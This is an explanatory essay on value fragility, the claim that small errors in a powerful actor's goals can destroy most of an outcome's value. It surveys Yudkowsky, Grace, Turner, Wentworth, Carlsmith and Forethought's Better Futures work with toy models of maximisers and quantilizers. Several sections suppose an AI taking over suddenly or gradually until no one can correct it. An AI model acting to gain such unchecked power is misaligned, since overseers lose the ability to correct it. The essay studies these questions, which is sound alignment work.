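# Value fragility: how much the value of outcomes depends on small changes in what key actors want

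## Where the claim that value is fragile comes from

Value fragility is the claim that a small change in what key actors want can destroy most of an outcome's value. An actor is any person, institution or machine whose choices affect the outcome. The claim grew out of writing on artificial intelligence in the late 2000s, and people mostly use it to argue that a powerful AI could be disastrous even if its designers came close to giving it the right goals. It applies equally to a government with slightly wrong aims, if that government has enough control over what happens.

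Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the claim in his essay *Value is Fragile*, posted on 29 January 2009. He argued that the future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless "a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. A goal system is whatever determines an actor's aims, and metamorals are roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals.

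The essay supports this with imagined minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece. A mind without boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over, finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another has every feeling that humans enjoy, but not the idea that those feelings should be about something real. It has the sensation of making a discovery or helping a friend when there is no discovery or friend. Yudkowsky also imagines an agent that values everything humans do except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he does not quite know whether this last case is possible.

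Yudkowsky argues that a highly intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored as humans do. Boredom presumably evolved for a reason, but he thinks that reason explains only part of the feeling. An actor unsure of its options does well to try new ones for a while, but once further search is no longer worthwhile, it does best to repeat the best option it has found. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which he takes to be an accident of how evolution built them.

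His thesis is broader than his examples. "Not every single blow will shatter all value", he writes, but more than one possible blow will. This allows for a great many harmless errors, and he doesn't estimate how common the fatal ones are. He leaves most of the supporting argument to his earlier blog posts and says the essay just delivers the conclusion.

### Utility functions, maximisers and proxies

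The minds in these examples all maximise a utility function, a design familiar to economists and AI researchers. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the actor prefers. A maximiser always picks the available option with the highest number. If it is unsure what an option will lead to, it averages the numbers of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which makes it an expected utility maximiser. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, whose utility function counts only paperclips, so it is indifferent to people rather than hostile to them.

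A maximiser will give up anything its utility function leaves out for any gain, however small, in what the function includes. Suppose a program picks a family's holiday from a thousand packages by scoring weather, food and price, but the score leaves out the family's wish to stay together. Almost every package keeps the family together, so a random pick would do fine. But the program picks the package with the highest score, so it will split the family between two hotels if that saves forty pounds.

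The program's score is a proxy, a goal that resembles what the family values without matching it, and that the program pursues in its place. Trouble with proxies is much older than the debate about AI. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, the managers of a call centre might notice that their best staff handle the most calls per hour, which makes calls per hour a decent guide to good service. They start paying by the call. Staff now hurry, and some of them hang up on callers with difficult problems. Calls per hour go up, but fewer customers get their problems solved.

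Value fragility looks like an extreme case of Goodhart's law, in which far stronger optimization is applied to the whole future rather than to a call centre. But the law doesn't establish that value is fragile, since paying call centre staff for each call makes their service worse but doesn't usually make it worthless.

Yudkowsky expects the loss to be nearly total because valuable things come about through the efforts of something that values them. If everything that cares about a worthwhile universe is gone, nothing is left to produce one. It follows that nobody would be optimising the future for human values, but not that the future would contain hardly anything humans value. A reply in the discussion of *On the fragility of values* points out that no one is trying to maximise carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces an enormous amount of it. The same reply notes that many of the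 things people value are means to other ends. An actor that doesn't value such a thing for its own sake might still make plenty of it because it is useful.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, later suggested a premise that would close the gap. A world that is even decent by human standards takes resources, and those resources would serve most goals better if used for something else. On this view, by-products last only as long as they are useful or take few resources to keep. That seems right for an actor that can rebuild the world to suit itself, but it is much less clear for one that has to work with existing people and institutions, because much of what humans value is then useful to it.

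### Complexity and orthogonality

The claim that value is fragile often appears alongside two related claims, complexity of value and orthogonality. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) set out the institute's outlook as theses on what it called purely factual questions about AI, and gave each of the three claims its own entry. MIRI illustrated fragility with the example of a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's number correctly does not reach a person who is ninety per cent similar to him.

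The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The weak form is only that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. The strong form adds that such a mind need not be twisted or inefficient. Both forms are about which goals an intelligent actor could have, so they don't settle what happens when a goal is slightly wrong.

Suppose diamond were the only thing of any value. An actor scores a kilogram of diamond at 99 points and a kilogram of paperclips at 1, and the two take the same resources to make. Its goal is slightly wrong, since paperclips are worth nothing, but if it is a maximiser it will make only diamond, so the mistake loses no value. Value in this world isn't fragile to errors of this kind, even though orthogonality can still be true, since an equally clever actor could have wanted only paperclips.

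Complexity of value is the claim that human values take a lot of information to state. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people seem to want for their own sake, including life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. According to this claim, no short rule generates the list, and many of its entries would take pages to define.

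Fragility depends on how the parts of a value combine, and it is different from complexity. The two get mixed up partly because some authors count fragility as a part of complexity. Suppose a collector wants ten thousand particular books, chosen by no rule, and cares about each of them equally. Her wishes are complex, because her agent needs a list of all ten thousand titles. But they aren't fragile, because each book is worth something without the others. If one title drops off the list, the agent still brings home 9,999 of the books, and she loses a hundredth of one per cent of the value. A telephone number takes only ten digits to state, but it is fragile because nine correct digits are worth nothing without the tenth.

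*Formalizing the fragility of values* makes a similar point mathematically. Putting a minus sign in front of a utility function changes its description by about one bit, yet a maximiser will then bring about the worst outcome it can reach. If values instead behave like a smooth bowl-shaped function, a slight shift in them has a slight effect, which the piece takes to be the usual case. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is still defining them and may leave something out, but fairly robust to small additions once they have been fully specified as a utility function.

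After language models such as GPT-4 began to give sensible answers to moral questions, some critics concluded that MIRI had been wrong about both the complexity and the fragility of value. Good answers do suggest that a machine can learn a great deal of what humans care about, which bears on how much of a practical obstacle complexity is. But they are little evidence about what would happen if a powerful actor optimised hard for a model's slightly mistaken picture of human values.

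### Grace's two objections

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned this last step in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (Grace, 2019), which she introduced as a post about her own confusions. In her summary of the traditional argument, people would struggle to describe the future they want, and most futures that match a slightly mistaken description would be worthless. She agreed that people would not get human values exactly right, whether they trained a machine to learn them or spent a century drafting them by hand, but she doubted that exactness mattered so much.

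Grace first objected that the standard examples remove a value entirely. A mind with no dislike of repetition is a poor guide to one that dislikes repetition slightly less than we do. She expected values learned from data to be slightly off rather than missing, much as a machine-learned picture of a face tends to look like a face.

As a criticism of the evidence in the 2009 essay this seems to me hard to resist. 

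Each of the essay's thought experiments removes part of human value entirely, so none of them can show what a slight misweighting would do. MIRI's version describes an alien species that shares almost all of human value but has its "boredom" setting turned down. These aliens might spend most of their computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. This version turns boredom down rather than removing it, but the aliens' setting is much lower than the human one, so the case leaves open what a slightly lower setting would do.

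Grace's other objection is that the argument assumes an AI that takes over the world suddenly and keeps its values permanently. She agreed that imperfect alignment would then be a big problem, though not obviously one that wipes out all value. But perhaps AI will only become a large part of the world's systems, and people will keep modifying and replacing it. In that case, much would depend on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. She pointed out that many actors, including corporations and political processes, already have aims that diverge from broad human values, and that law and social pressure partly correct for this. She found this situation alarming already, but did not think it obvious that imperfectly aligned AI would make it worse. Even if an AI's slightly wrong values did eventually become permanent, the result might be a "wondrous utopia" that merely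 fell short of the best one.

One commenter answered that today's misaligned actors do limited damage because none is much stronger than the rest. No government, for example, has eliminated dissent. An actor more powerful than most others combined would face no such check, and it might reach that position gradually, through steps that each looked worthwhile. If that is right, a slow takeover could be as bad as a sudden one, and its speed matters less than whether anyone can still correct the actor afterward.

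### Turner's diagnosis

About a year after Grace's essay appeared, Turner assessed it for LessWrong's annual review, in which the forum's users reassess older posts. He thought the essay was good but the debate around it was confused, and he advised against including the essay in the review's final selection. He complained that people were arguing over whether value is fragile without noticing that they had different claims in mind.

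Turner traced the problem to a step that Grace's summary of the argument leaves out. A slightly wrong description of a good future can do harm only once an actor pursues it, and the outcome then depends on what the actor is like and what surrounds it. Someone who expects a superintelligent maximiser to take over within days will say that value is fragile, while someone who expects many limited AI systems, with incentives that keep them roughly in line, will say that it isn't. The two might agree completely about human values, and even about how far the AI's goals are from them, but disagree about how AI will develop.

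He added that *Value is Fragile* never claimed that anyone would build a maximiser with a badly written utility function. Its thesis was about what has to steer the future for it to be any good. Concluding from this that aligning AI is difficult takes further argument, and Turner credited Grace with seeing this.

The diagnosis fits one of Grace's objections much better than the other. Her doubts about sudden takeover do concern the course of AI development, and she had named that assumption herself. But her complaint about deleted values concerns the thesis itself, because it is about which changes in an actor's goals are supposed to be ruinous. Two people who agreed on every forecast about AI could still disagree about that.

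Turner proposed treating fragility as a measure of sensitivity. In his words, it "quantifies the robustness of outcome value to perturbation of the 'motivations' of key actors", under dynamics specified in advance. A perturbation is a change that an analyst makes to what an actor wants while holding the dynamics fixed. The dynamics are everything else, such as the actor's abilities, how it chooses, and the institutions around it.

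The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term differently from Turner. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), he defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems "tend to lead in importantly-different directions" under extreme optimisation. This makes extreme optimisation part of the definition. It also defines fragility by the direction of outcomes rather than their value, and two futures can lie in very different directions and both be good. Carlsmith's value fragility is a claim that is either true or false, whereas Turner's is a matter of degree, which can vary with the actor, the error and the world in which the actor operates.

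## The definition: motivations, dynamics and the value of outcomes

Turner stated his definition in prose, so the notation here is a paraphrase and not his own. Let s be the starting state of the world and m the motivations of the key actors. The dynamics D turn these into an outcome, D(s, m). An evaluator, the person or group whose standard counts, scores that outcome with a value function V. The analyst then replaces m with a slightly different motivation m′, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the two scores:

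loss = V(D(s, m)) − V(D(s, m′))

If the dynamics involve chance, each score is an average over the outcomes that might follow.

For the program that books a family's holiday, the starting state s is the thousand packages on sale. The motivation m is a score that includes the family's wish to stay together, and m′ is the same score without it. D includes the program's rule of booking whichever package scores highest. V measures how good a holiday is for the family. It is the same function under m and m′, because the family minds being split between two hotels whether or not the score includes their wish to stay together.

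In most arguments about fragility, m is the evaluator's own values, so the loss is how much worse the outcome is when the actor's values differ slightly from them. The definition also works if m is already flawed, but then the loss can be negative, since a second mistake may cancel the first. Loss differs from regret, which is the best attainable outcome value minus the value obtained. An actor that wants exactly the right things but is bad at getting them has high regret even when its motivation is unperturbed.

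### A thousand outcomes

An invented example shows how much depends on the dynamics. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes with true values 0.000, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. The actor rates every outcome correctly except the worst, which it rates 1, higher than any other. If the actor is a maximiser, it picks the worst outcome and gets a value of 0 instead of the 0.999 it would have got with correct ratings.

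A quantilizer is an actor that picks at random from the top fraction q of its options, as weighted by some base distribution. With the same faulty ratings as before and a q of 10%, its top hundred outcomes are the worst one and the 99 best. If the base distribution is uniform, the quantilizer is equally likely to pick any of them. It obtains about 0.94 on average, so the faulty ratings barely reduce the value it gets.

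| Dynamics | Value with correct ratings | Value with the one mistake | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 0.9495 | 0.9405 | 0.009 |
| Maximiser that cannot reach the worst outcome | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Actor that picks at random from all 1,000 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0 |

The random actor loses nothing because it ignores its own ratings. It also does badly every time, so low fragility does not mean the outcome is good.

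Optimisation can also be stronger or weaker. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) represents an actor's optimising power by a number k. One example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(k × rating), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and as k rises, probability shifts towards the outcomes with the highest ratings.

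With the faulty ratings above and a uniform start, this actor obtains about 0.50 at k = 0. The figure rises to about 0.94 at k = 30, then falls to 0.37 at k = 1,000 and to almost nothing at k = 10,000. At moderate power, the bad outcome is one of many with high ratings. At very high power, the gap between ratings of 1 and 0.999 decides the result. Someone who watched this actor only up to k = 30 would see its results improve and have no reason to suspect the mistake in its ratings.

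### Worst-case loss, average loss and the existence of a bad error

The loss so far belongs to a single perturbation. To say how fragile value is in general, one has to consider all the perturbations up to some size e, which takes a rule for measuring how far apart two motivations are. The choice of rule is a hard problem in its own right. For the thousand outcomes, let the distance simply be the share of outcomes that the actor misrates, so that a size of one in a thousand allows a single mistake. (A rule that looked at the largest error in any one rating would call this same mistake enormous.)

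Worst-case fragility at size e is the largest loss that any m′ within distance e of m can cause. For the maximiser, it is 0.999. Average fragility is the mean loss over the same set of perturbations, and it can be far smaller. Suppose the mistake replaces the rating of one randomly chosen outcome with a random number between 0 and 1. It does serious damage only if the new rating exceeds 0.999, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The average loss is then about 0.0005.

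But this average depends heavily on how mistakes arise. If every mistake instead moves a randomly chosen outcome to the top of the list, the average loss is about 0.5, which is a thousand times higher, though the size of the perturbation and the worst case are unchanged. Anyone who claims that value is fragile on average therefore needs to say which errors are likely. A claim about the worst case doesn't require this, but it gives little idea of what to expect.

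People who call value fragile sometimes mean only that some ruinous perturbation exists. If they specify its size, they are claiming that the worst-case measure, the largest loss, exceeds some threshold. The claim is much weaker if they don't specify a size. Almost any actor with the power to do great harm would do it if someone completely reversed its goal, and nobody on either side of the debate denies this. Yudkowsky's remark that more than one possible blow would shatter all value is a claim of this weaker kind.

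Cross and colleagues prove existence claims of the kind that does specify a size. They call a motivation η-catastrophic, where η (eta) is some level of true value, if optimising for it always drives the expected true value to η or below as optimising power grows without limit. This has to hold for any starting probabilities and for every optimiser. By an optimiser they mean any process that

- leaves the starting probabilities alone at zero power,
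- never lowers the expected rating as power increases, and
- in the limit, concentrates all probability on outcomes with ratings as close to the top as you like.

A motivation is catastrophic without qualification if η is the lowest possible value. The definition covers a family of dynamics, all of which behave like a maximiser in the end. It excludes a quantilizer that keeps q at 10%, however capable the quantilizer is.

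One theorem by Cross and colleagues concerns a world with finitely many outcomes, where humans value some outcomes more than others and no outcome is perfect. The designers test an AI's ratings and accept it if it misrates no more than a share β (beta) of the outcomes. Cross and colleagues show that a catastrophic motivation can pass exactly when the test allows at least one mistake. They prove this by giving the worst outcome a rating of 1, as in the example above. They illustrate the theorem with an AI that controls two railway switches. It rates three of the four settings correctly but gives a perfect score to the setting that makes two trains collide.

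This settles the existence question for that model, but not how worried to be. As the paper stresses, the likelihood of a catastrophic motivation depends on how probable each possible error is, which the model leaves out. The paper suggests giving simpler functions a higher probability, since machine learning seems to favour them. But a function can be simple in one description language and complicated in another, so one can make a given function as probable or improbable as one likes by changing the language.

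### Changed choices and lost value

A tiny change in motivation can completely change an actor's choice with little loss of value. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) contains a proof about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as possible. The proof starts from a case where several actions tie for best. Any increase in the reward for one of them, however small, makes it the only best action, so the actor's behaviour can change abruptly even though its reward has barely changed.

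By the original reward, however, the actions were equally good, so the jump loses no value if that reward matched what the evaluator cares about. If the reward left something out, as the holiday program's score did, the jump can lose a lot of value. Taking a penny off the price of one of two tied packages could be enough to split the family up.

Sudden jumps like this may also be rare. An appendix to *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) describes an agent whose reward is c times its position x, so it should go right when c is positive and left when c is negative. A small change in c reverses the direction it should go only when c is near zero.

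Suppose the agent can move anywhere between −1 and 1. If the true c is 1, an error of up to 0.1 in c makes no difference. If the true c is 0.05 and every error of up to 0.1 in either direction is equally likely, the agent moves in the wrong direction a quarter of the time and loses 0.1 when it does, for an average loss of 0.025. How serious a loss of 0.1 is depends on the scale, because it is small in absolute terms but is the whole difference between the best and worst outcomes in this case.

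### What belongs in the dynamics

In a reply to Turner's review, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed with most of it but objected to "dragging in all this stuff about dynamics". He thought the idea of fragile value was useful because people could work out once whether human values are fragile, then apply the answer to any scenario, such as a sudden takeover by one AI or a world of many limited systems. He admitted that the answer obviously depends on the scenario, and proposed building that dependence into the measure of distance.

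Turner asked whether the question made sense without some dynamics. Wentworth thought it did, as long as one knew which perturbations to consider, because how they came about didn't matter.

Wentworth took "dynamics" to include the process that produces the errors, whereas Turner meant everything that happens once an actor has the wrong goal. Turner explained that he picks one variable, such as a maximiser's utility function, perturbs it in various ways, and counts everything else as dynamics. The analyst introduces the perturbations, rather than anything inside the imagined scenario. Replacing the maximiser with a quantilizer, or changing the society around it, would be a change to the dynamics, not a perturbation.

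Wentworth then restated the idea to check his understanding. An actor chooses the action X that gives the highest expected utility, E[u(X)]. If the utility function changes from u to u′, the actor chooses X′ instead. Value is robust to the change if E[u(X′)] is nearly as high as E[u(X)].

Wentworth added that utility depends on an action X through the world-state W that the action brings about, so u(X) is really u(W(X)). He proposed setting X aside and studying u(W) directly, asking which changes to u leave the top-ranked world-state nearly as good as before when the search covers only states that satisfy some constraint. The dynamics of a particular scenario determine which states the actor can reach, so they enter as the constraint. Turner replied that this was basically what he had in mind. He thought it might be a good start for a research agenda, though he hadn't decided whether there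 were good theorems to find.

Wentworth also sketched how one might answer this, by starting from the best possible world-state and measuring how steeply u falls as the world moves away from it in each direction. (Mathematically, this means taking a second-order approximation of u and finding the directions in which it curves most and least.) If the constraint allows movement only in directions that barely lower u, any state the actor can reach nearby is almost as good as the best. If it allows movement in directions that lower u a lot, a perturbation that shifts the actor's favourite state that way will make the outcome much worse.

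He warned that this toy model had a very long list of problems. One must be that it describes only states near the best one, whereas the maximiser with a thousand outcomes goes directly to the worst one.

Wentworth's version is attractive because it separates the shape of a value function from the account of who acts on it, so mathematicians could study it without agreeing on any forecast. It also handles the case of a maximiser that can't reach the worst outcome, because that inability is a constraint on reachable states.

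However, it still assumes that the actor takes the highest-ranked state it can reach. The maximiser and the quantilizer can reach the same thousand outcomes, so no constraint of this kind distinguishes them, although one loses more than a hundred times as much as the other. Letting the actor choose between lotteries over outcomes, and allowing it only the lottery that a quantilizer would run, would not solve the problem. That lottery depends on the actor's ratings, so the constraint would change with every perturbation, and the definition would again fail to separate values from dynamics. A similar problem arises when several actors have different goals, since the outcome they produce together may not be at the top of anyone's ranking.

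Turner's version covers all of these cases because D can be anything. His own example of social dynamics is the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. He suggested that if a society had learned to manage such systems before adopting them, its people would have given up less of their attention to them, and value would have been less fragile to flaws in how companies trained the systems. But the definition is so general that it can't be used to assess the fragility of human values alone. The analyst has to describe a whole scenario before calculating anything.

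The analyst also has to decide what counts as motivation and what counts as dynamics, which isn't always obvious. For example, if an official never breaks the law because she values obedience, her obedience is part of m, and a perturbation might weaken it. If she obeys because the courts would stop her from doing otherwise, her obedience is part of D and survives any perturbation of what she wants. Two analysts could classify the same official's obedience differently and so report very different degrees of fragility.

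AI systems that learn their goals raise the same question. Turner noted that perturbing the training of such a system is different from perturbing the utility function of a finished maximiser. If the analyst alters the training data, the learning process becomes part of the dynamics and may shrink or magnify the error before the system acts.

Ecologists have had a comparable argument about whether an ecosystem has a certain fragility even if nothing ever disturbs it. *The fragility of ecosystems*, a review of how conservationists use the term, concludes that nobody could quantify such a property, and that the only fragility anyone can observe is the kind that actual disturbances reveal. The bare statement that human value is fragile has the same problem, because it doesn't specify a perturbation. Turner and Wentworth both avoid this problem by insisting on saying which perturbations are at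 issue.

### Carlsmith's definition and the question of reflection

Carlsmith's short definition of value fragility was about where slightly different value systems lead, while the fuller one in the same essay is about how valuable the resulting futures are. Suppose two agents, A and B, have slightly different values on reflection, meaning the values each would endorse after an idealised process of thinking them through. Value fragility is the claim that a future "optimized very intensely" for A's values will, by default, be quite low in value according to B's.

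In the notation above, B is the evaluator, m is B's values, and m′ is A's. Carlsmith's claim doesn't specify how small the difference between m and m′ has to be, but it does specify the dynamics, in which something optimises the future very hard for m′. Of the actors in the table, only the maximiser with every outcome in reach is a fair model of this. The quantilizer's good results with the same faulty ratings aren't evidence against the claim, because it isn't about quantilizers. The claim is about what to expect "by default" from a slight difference in values, so the existence of one ruinous perturbation would not be enough to establish it.

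Carlsmith treats whether anyone will optimise the future this hard as a separate question. He also asks how intense the optimisation must be for the argument to work. Even a mild effort to make paperclips produces little that people value, but a desire for paperclips differs from human values much more than slightly. He contrasts this with an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. He finds it much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimise, and in what circumstances, before it acted very differently from one that understood the words properly.

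Even if the distance between two motivations is the same in both directions, the loss can depend greatly on which one the evaluator has. Carlsmith mentions one agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist and another that wants as many as possible. The first would be perfectly happy with the second's ideal future, but the second might find the first's ideal future almost worthless.

Carlsmith distinguishes value fragility from "extremely non-convergent reflection", his name for the claim that two agents with slightly different preferences, desires and ethical convictions will end up with at least somewhat different values after reflection. That claim is about how people arrive at their values, not what happens when someone acts on them.

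Either claim could be true without the other. A wide range of people might settle on exactly the same values after reflection, even if any slight difference in values would lead to very different futures. Or two sisters might reflect for years, end up with slightly different values, and each still be delighted with the other's ideal world.

If both claims are true, you should expect to dislike a future that someone else has optimised intensely for their own considered values, even if that person is very like you. Carlsmith doubts this. His best guess is that non-convergent reflection is false, because small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values. He would not be surprised to find the futures that other people would choose after reflection pretty great by his own standards. This is an intuition about human beings, which he doesn't argue for at length, and it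 may be a poor guide to a mind that starts out much less like ours.

The distinction between a person's desires before reflection and their values after it affects what an analyst should perturb. If the analyst perturbs the desires, reflection is part of the dynamics and may remove the difference before anyone acts on it. Reflection can't do this if the analyst perturbs the values it has already produced.

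## How the loss is scored, and by whose values

Whether a loss of value is large or small depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose an evaluator scores a worthless future at 0, today's world at 1 and the best attainable future at 1,000,000. An actor with slightly wrong motivations brings about a future that scores 10,000. That future loses 99% of the value of the best attainable one, but it is still 10,000 times as good as today's world.

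Grace's wondrous utopia might well fall 99% short of the best one. Yudkowsky's "almost nothing of worth" could describe it if he meant a small fraction of the best. But *Value is Fragile* predicts something worse, a dull and pointless future, "Something whose loss you wouldn't mourn", which would have a value close to zero. People would certainly mourn the loss of Grace's utopia. So even proof that slightly wrong goals forfeit most of the attainable value would not show that Yudkowsky was right and Grace wrong.

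The right baseline depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to permit a powerful AI should compare the likely result with what people have now. The AI's designers, deciding whether to spend another ten years refining its goals, need to know how far the result would fall short of the best possible outcome. For someone weighing a flawed future against extinction, the comparison with a worthless future matters most.

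### A scale built from gambles

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), part of the "Better Futures" essay series from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill score futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future mostly great if it scores above 0.5, and near-best, or a eutopia, if it scores above 0.9.

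Futures between extinction, which scores 0, and the best feasible future, which scores 1, are scored using gambles. A future scores 0.5 if the evaluator would be equally happy with that future for certain or a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Evaluators who can't compare some futures at all don't fit on this scale. Anyone who says Grace's utopia loses 99% of the value is scoring it at 0.01, so they must be willing to swap it for a 2% chance of the best feasible future and a 98% chance of extinction.

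Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, war has ended, and animals suffer very little. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of their essay, compares this future with a 10% chance of the best one and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that intuition strongly favours the common-sense utopia, but they conclude that intuition is wrong.

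Low scores on this scale can mislead by making good futures sound barren. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns of this "missing mood". He argues that the joy and freedom in a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

### Linear and saturating value

Whether a utopia could be worth only 1% of the best future depends largely on how value grows with resources. For some evaluators the growth is linear, so twice as many flourishing people are twice as good, while for others it levels off, and beyond some point more of a good thing adds very little.

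Let r be the share of all attainable resources that goes to what the evaluator cares about. The linear evaluator below scores an outcome at r. The saturating one scores it at r / (r + 0.0001), which reaches half its upper limit when r is 0.0001.

| Share of resources used well | Linear value | Saturating value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.0099 |

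If an actor diverts 99% of the resources to something useless, the linear evaluator loses 99% of the value and the saturating one loses about 1%. The second loss is this small only because value saturates early. If the halfway point were a tenth of all resources instead of a ten-thousandth, the saturating evaluator would lose 90% of the value from the same diversion.

Saturation can also make up for poor use of resources. An actor might spend everything on lives that are each worth 1% of what the same resources could have produced. For the saturating evaluator, the number of such lives makes up nearly all of the difference, but only if each life has some value. The evaluator's verdict therefore depends heavily on whether a mind that replays one excellent experience forever produces a little value each time or none.

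### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. This is easiest to see with linear views, on which value grows in proportion to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value.

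Using all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because the best use of resources may be far better than almost any other. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what a future civilisation could create, but if the pattern holds, a universe full of merely happy people would fall far short of the best outcome.

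Moorhouse and MacAskill think most saturating views are fussy too. If the upper limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, then humanity can change the total only slightly. A curved function is almost straight over such a small range, so the view is linear in practice.

The limit might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Then the result depends on how the evaluator combines good and bad. For example, one future might have 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another 5 units of good and no bad. With the saturating function f(x) = x / (x + 1), an evaluator who applies f to the good and the bad separately, then subtracts, scores the mixed future at 0.41 and the pure one at 0.83. An evaluator who subtracts first, then applies f, scores the mixed future at 0.90 and the pure one still at 0.83.

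When goods and bads are scored separately, a tiny proportion of bad can greatly reduce a future's value. Suppose a common-sense utopia around a single star gets halfway to the upper limit, and the evaluator treats bad things symmetrically. Then one star system's worth of misery gets halfway to the lower limit. If a civilisation spread across every reachable star and one part in 10²² went wrong, it would contain that much misery, and the future would no longer count as mostly great.

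Subtracting the bad from the good first produces an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of bad would cancel out, and adding one common-sense utopia would raise the total value from that of extinction to that of a eutopia. They also point out that the view may favour extinction if bad futures have no lower limit, since a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a near-best one.

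These are real drawbacks of the easygoing view, but the alternative is to give up a common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of something better. A reader who finds that harder to accept could reasonably keep the easygoing view.

Someone unsure which view is right also has to put the views on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which a common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on one view and 0.8 on two others. If extinction and the best future each have the same value on all three views, the simple average is about 0.53. But this method makes the linear view's weight depend on the size of the reachable universe. When cosmologists began to realise in the 1920s that it was over a billion times larger than people had thought, that weight would have fallen to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd. The methods they find more plausible give the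 linear view more influence, but they draw no strong conclusion about which method is right.

### Value as a product

Their other argument is that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, in which case a very low score on any one of them greatly reduces the overall value. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. That person's wellbeing may be much closer to average than to the wellbeing of someone whose life is going well in every way.

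In the toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, about 7% of the value at the 99.9th percentile.

They list many ways for a factor to go wrong even when everyone is rich and content. A society might treat digital minds as property when they deserve rights. Or it might give them the vote and lose control to them, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. They say that often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

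*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a published reply, calls the model a major mistake because its factors never fall below zero. Humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or punish wrongdoers excessively, which might be worse than nothing. Moorhouse replies in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely. The omission matters for any measure of fragility because, on their scale, an error that leads to a future worse than extinction loses more than 100% of the value.

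The model is also less relevant to value fragility than it may seem. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many futures would be near-best if nobody seriously aimed for the best, while value fragility concerns an actor that aims at almost the right thing.

Suppose value is the product of two goods, x and y, and an actor has one unit of resources to divide between them. An even split gives the highest value, 0.25. An actor whose goal weights the goods 55 to 45 (it maximises x^0.55 × y^0.45) divides its resources in that proportion, which gives 0.2475, a loss of 1%. If its goal leaves out y, it spends everything on x and the value is zero. The product model supports Yudkowsky's examples, in which a value is missing, but it also supports Grace's complaint that we can learn little from them about slight errors. Small shortfalls can still compound when there are many factors. An outcome 10% short on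 each of fifty factors is worth about 0.5% of the best.

A reader in the discussion thread accepted that the target is narrow but doubted that people should aim at it. He compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, and thought it wiser to improve the ship than to steer for one small island it will probably miss. Moorhouse replied that making great futures more likely is a rule of thumb for doing the most expected good, and that he hopes the two approaches recommend similar actions. His example was the concentration of power, which looks bad under both.

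Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers how people might still reach a narrow target on purpose, by coming to agree on what is best or by striking bargains. MacAskill had earlier estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is less than 1% of what it might be. He and Moorhouse report that the arguments in this companion essay have changed their views significantly.

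### Whose values do the scoring

So far the evaluator has been anyone with a value function, but *Value is Fragile* uses human values as the standard. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that this is provincial, and that a galaxy of alien minds pursuing their own goals should also count as a good future. He replies that he would welcome a civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But wanting such a future is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't share it.

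This explains why he uses a human standard, but humans disagree about what that standard is. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* contrasts a future of rich and varied lives with one in which the same number of people all live copies of the highest-scoring life. Most people would much prefer the varied future, but many consequentialists, who judge by results alone, would rate the copies at least as highly. Moorhouse describes a similar split over AI successors, between people who think a great future must be recognisably human and those who think it must be radically different from humanity today.

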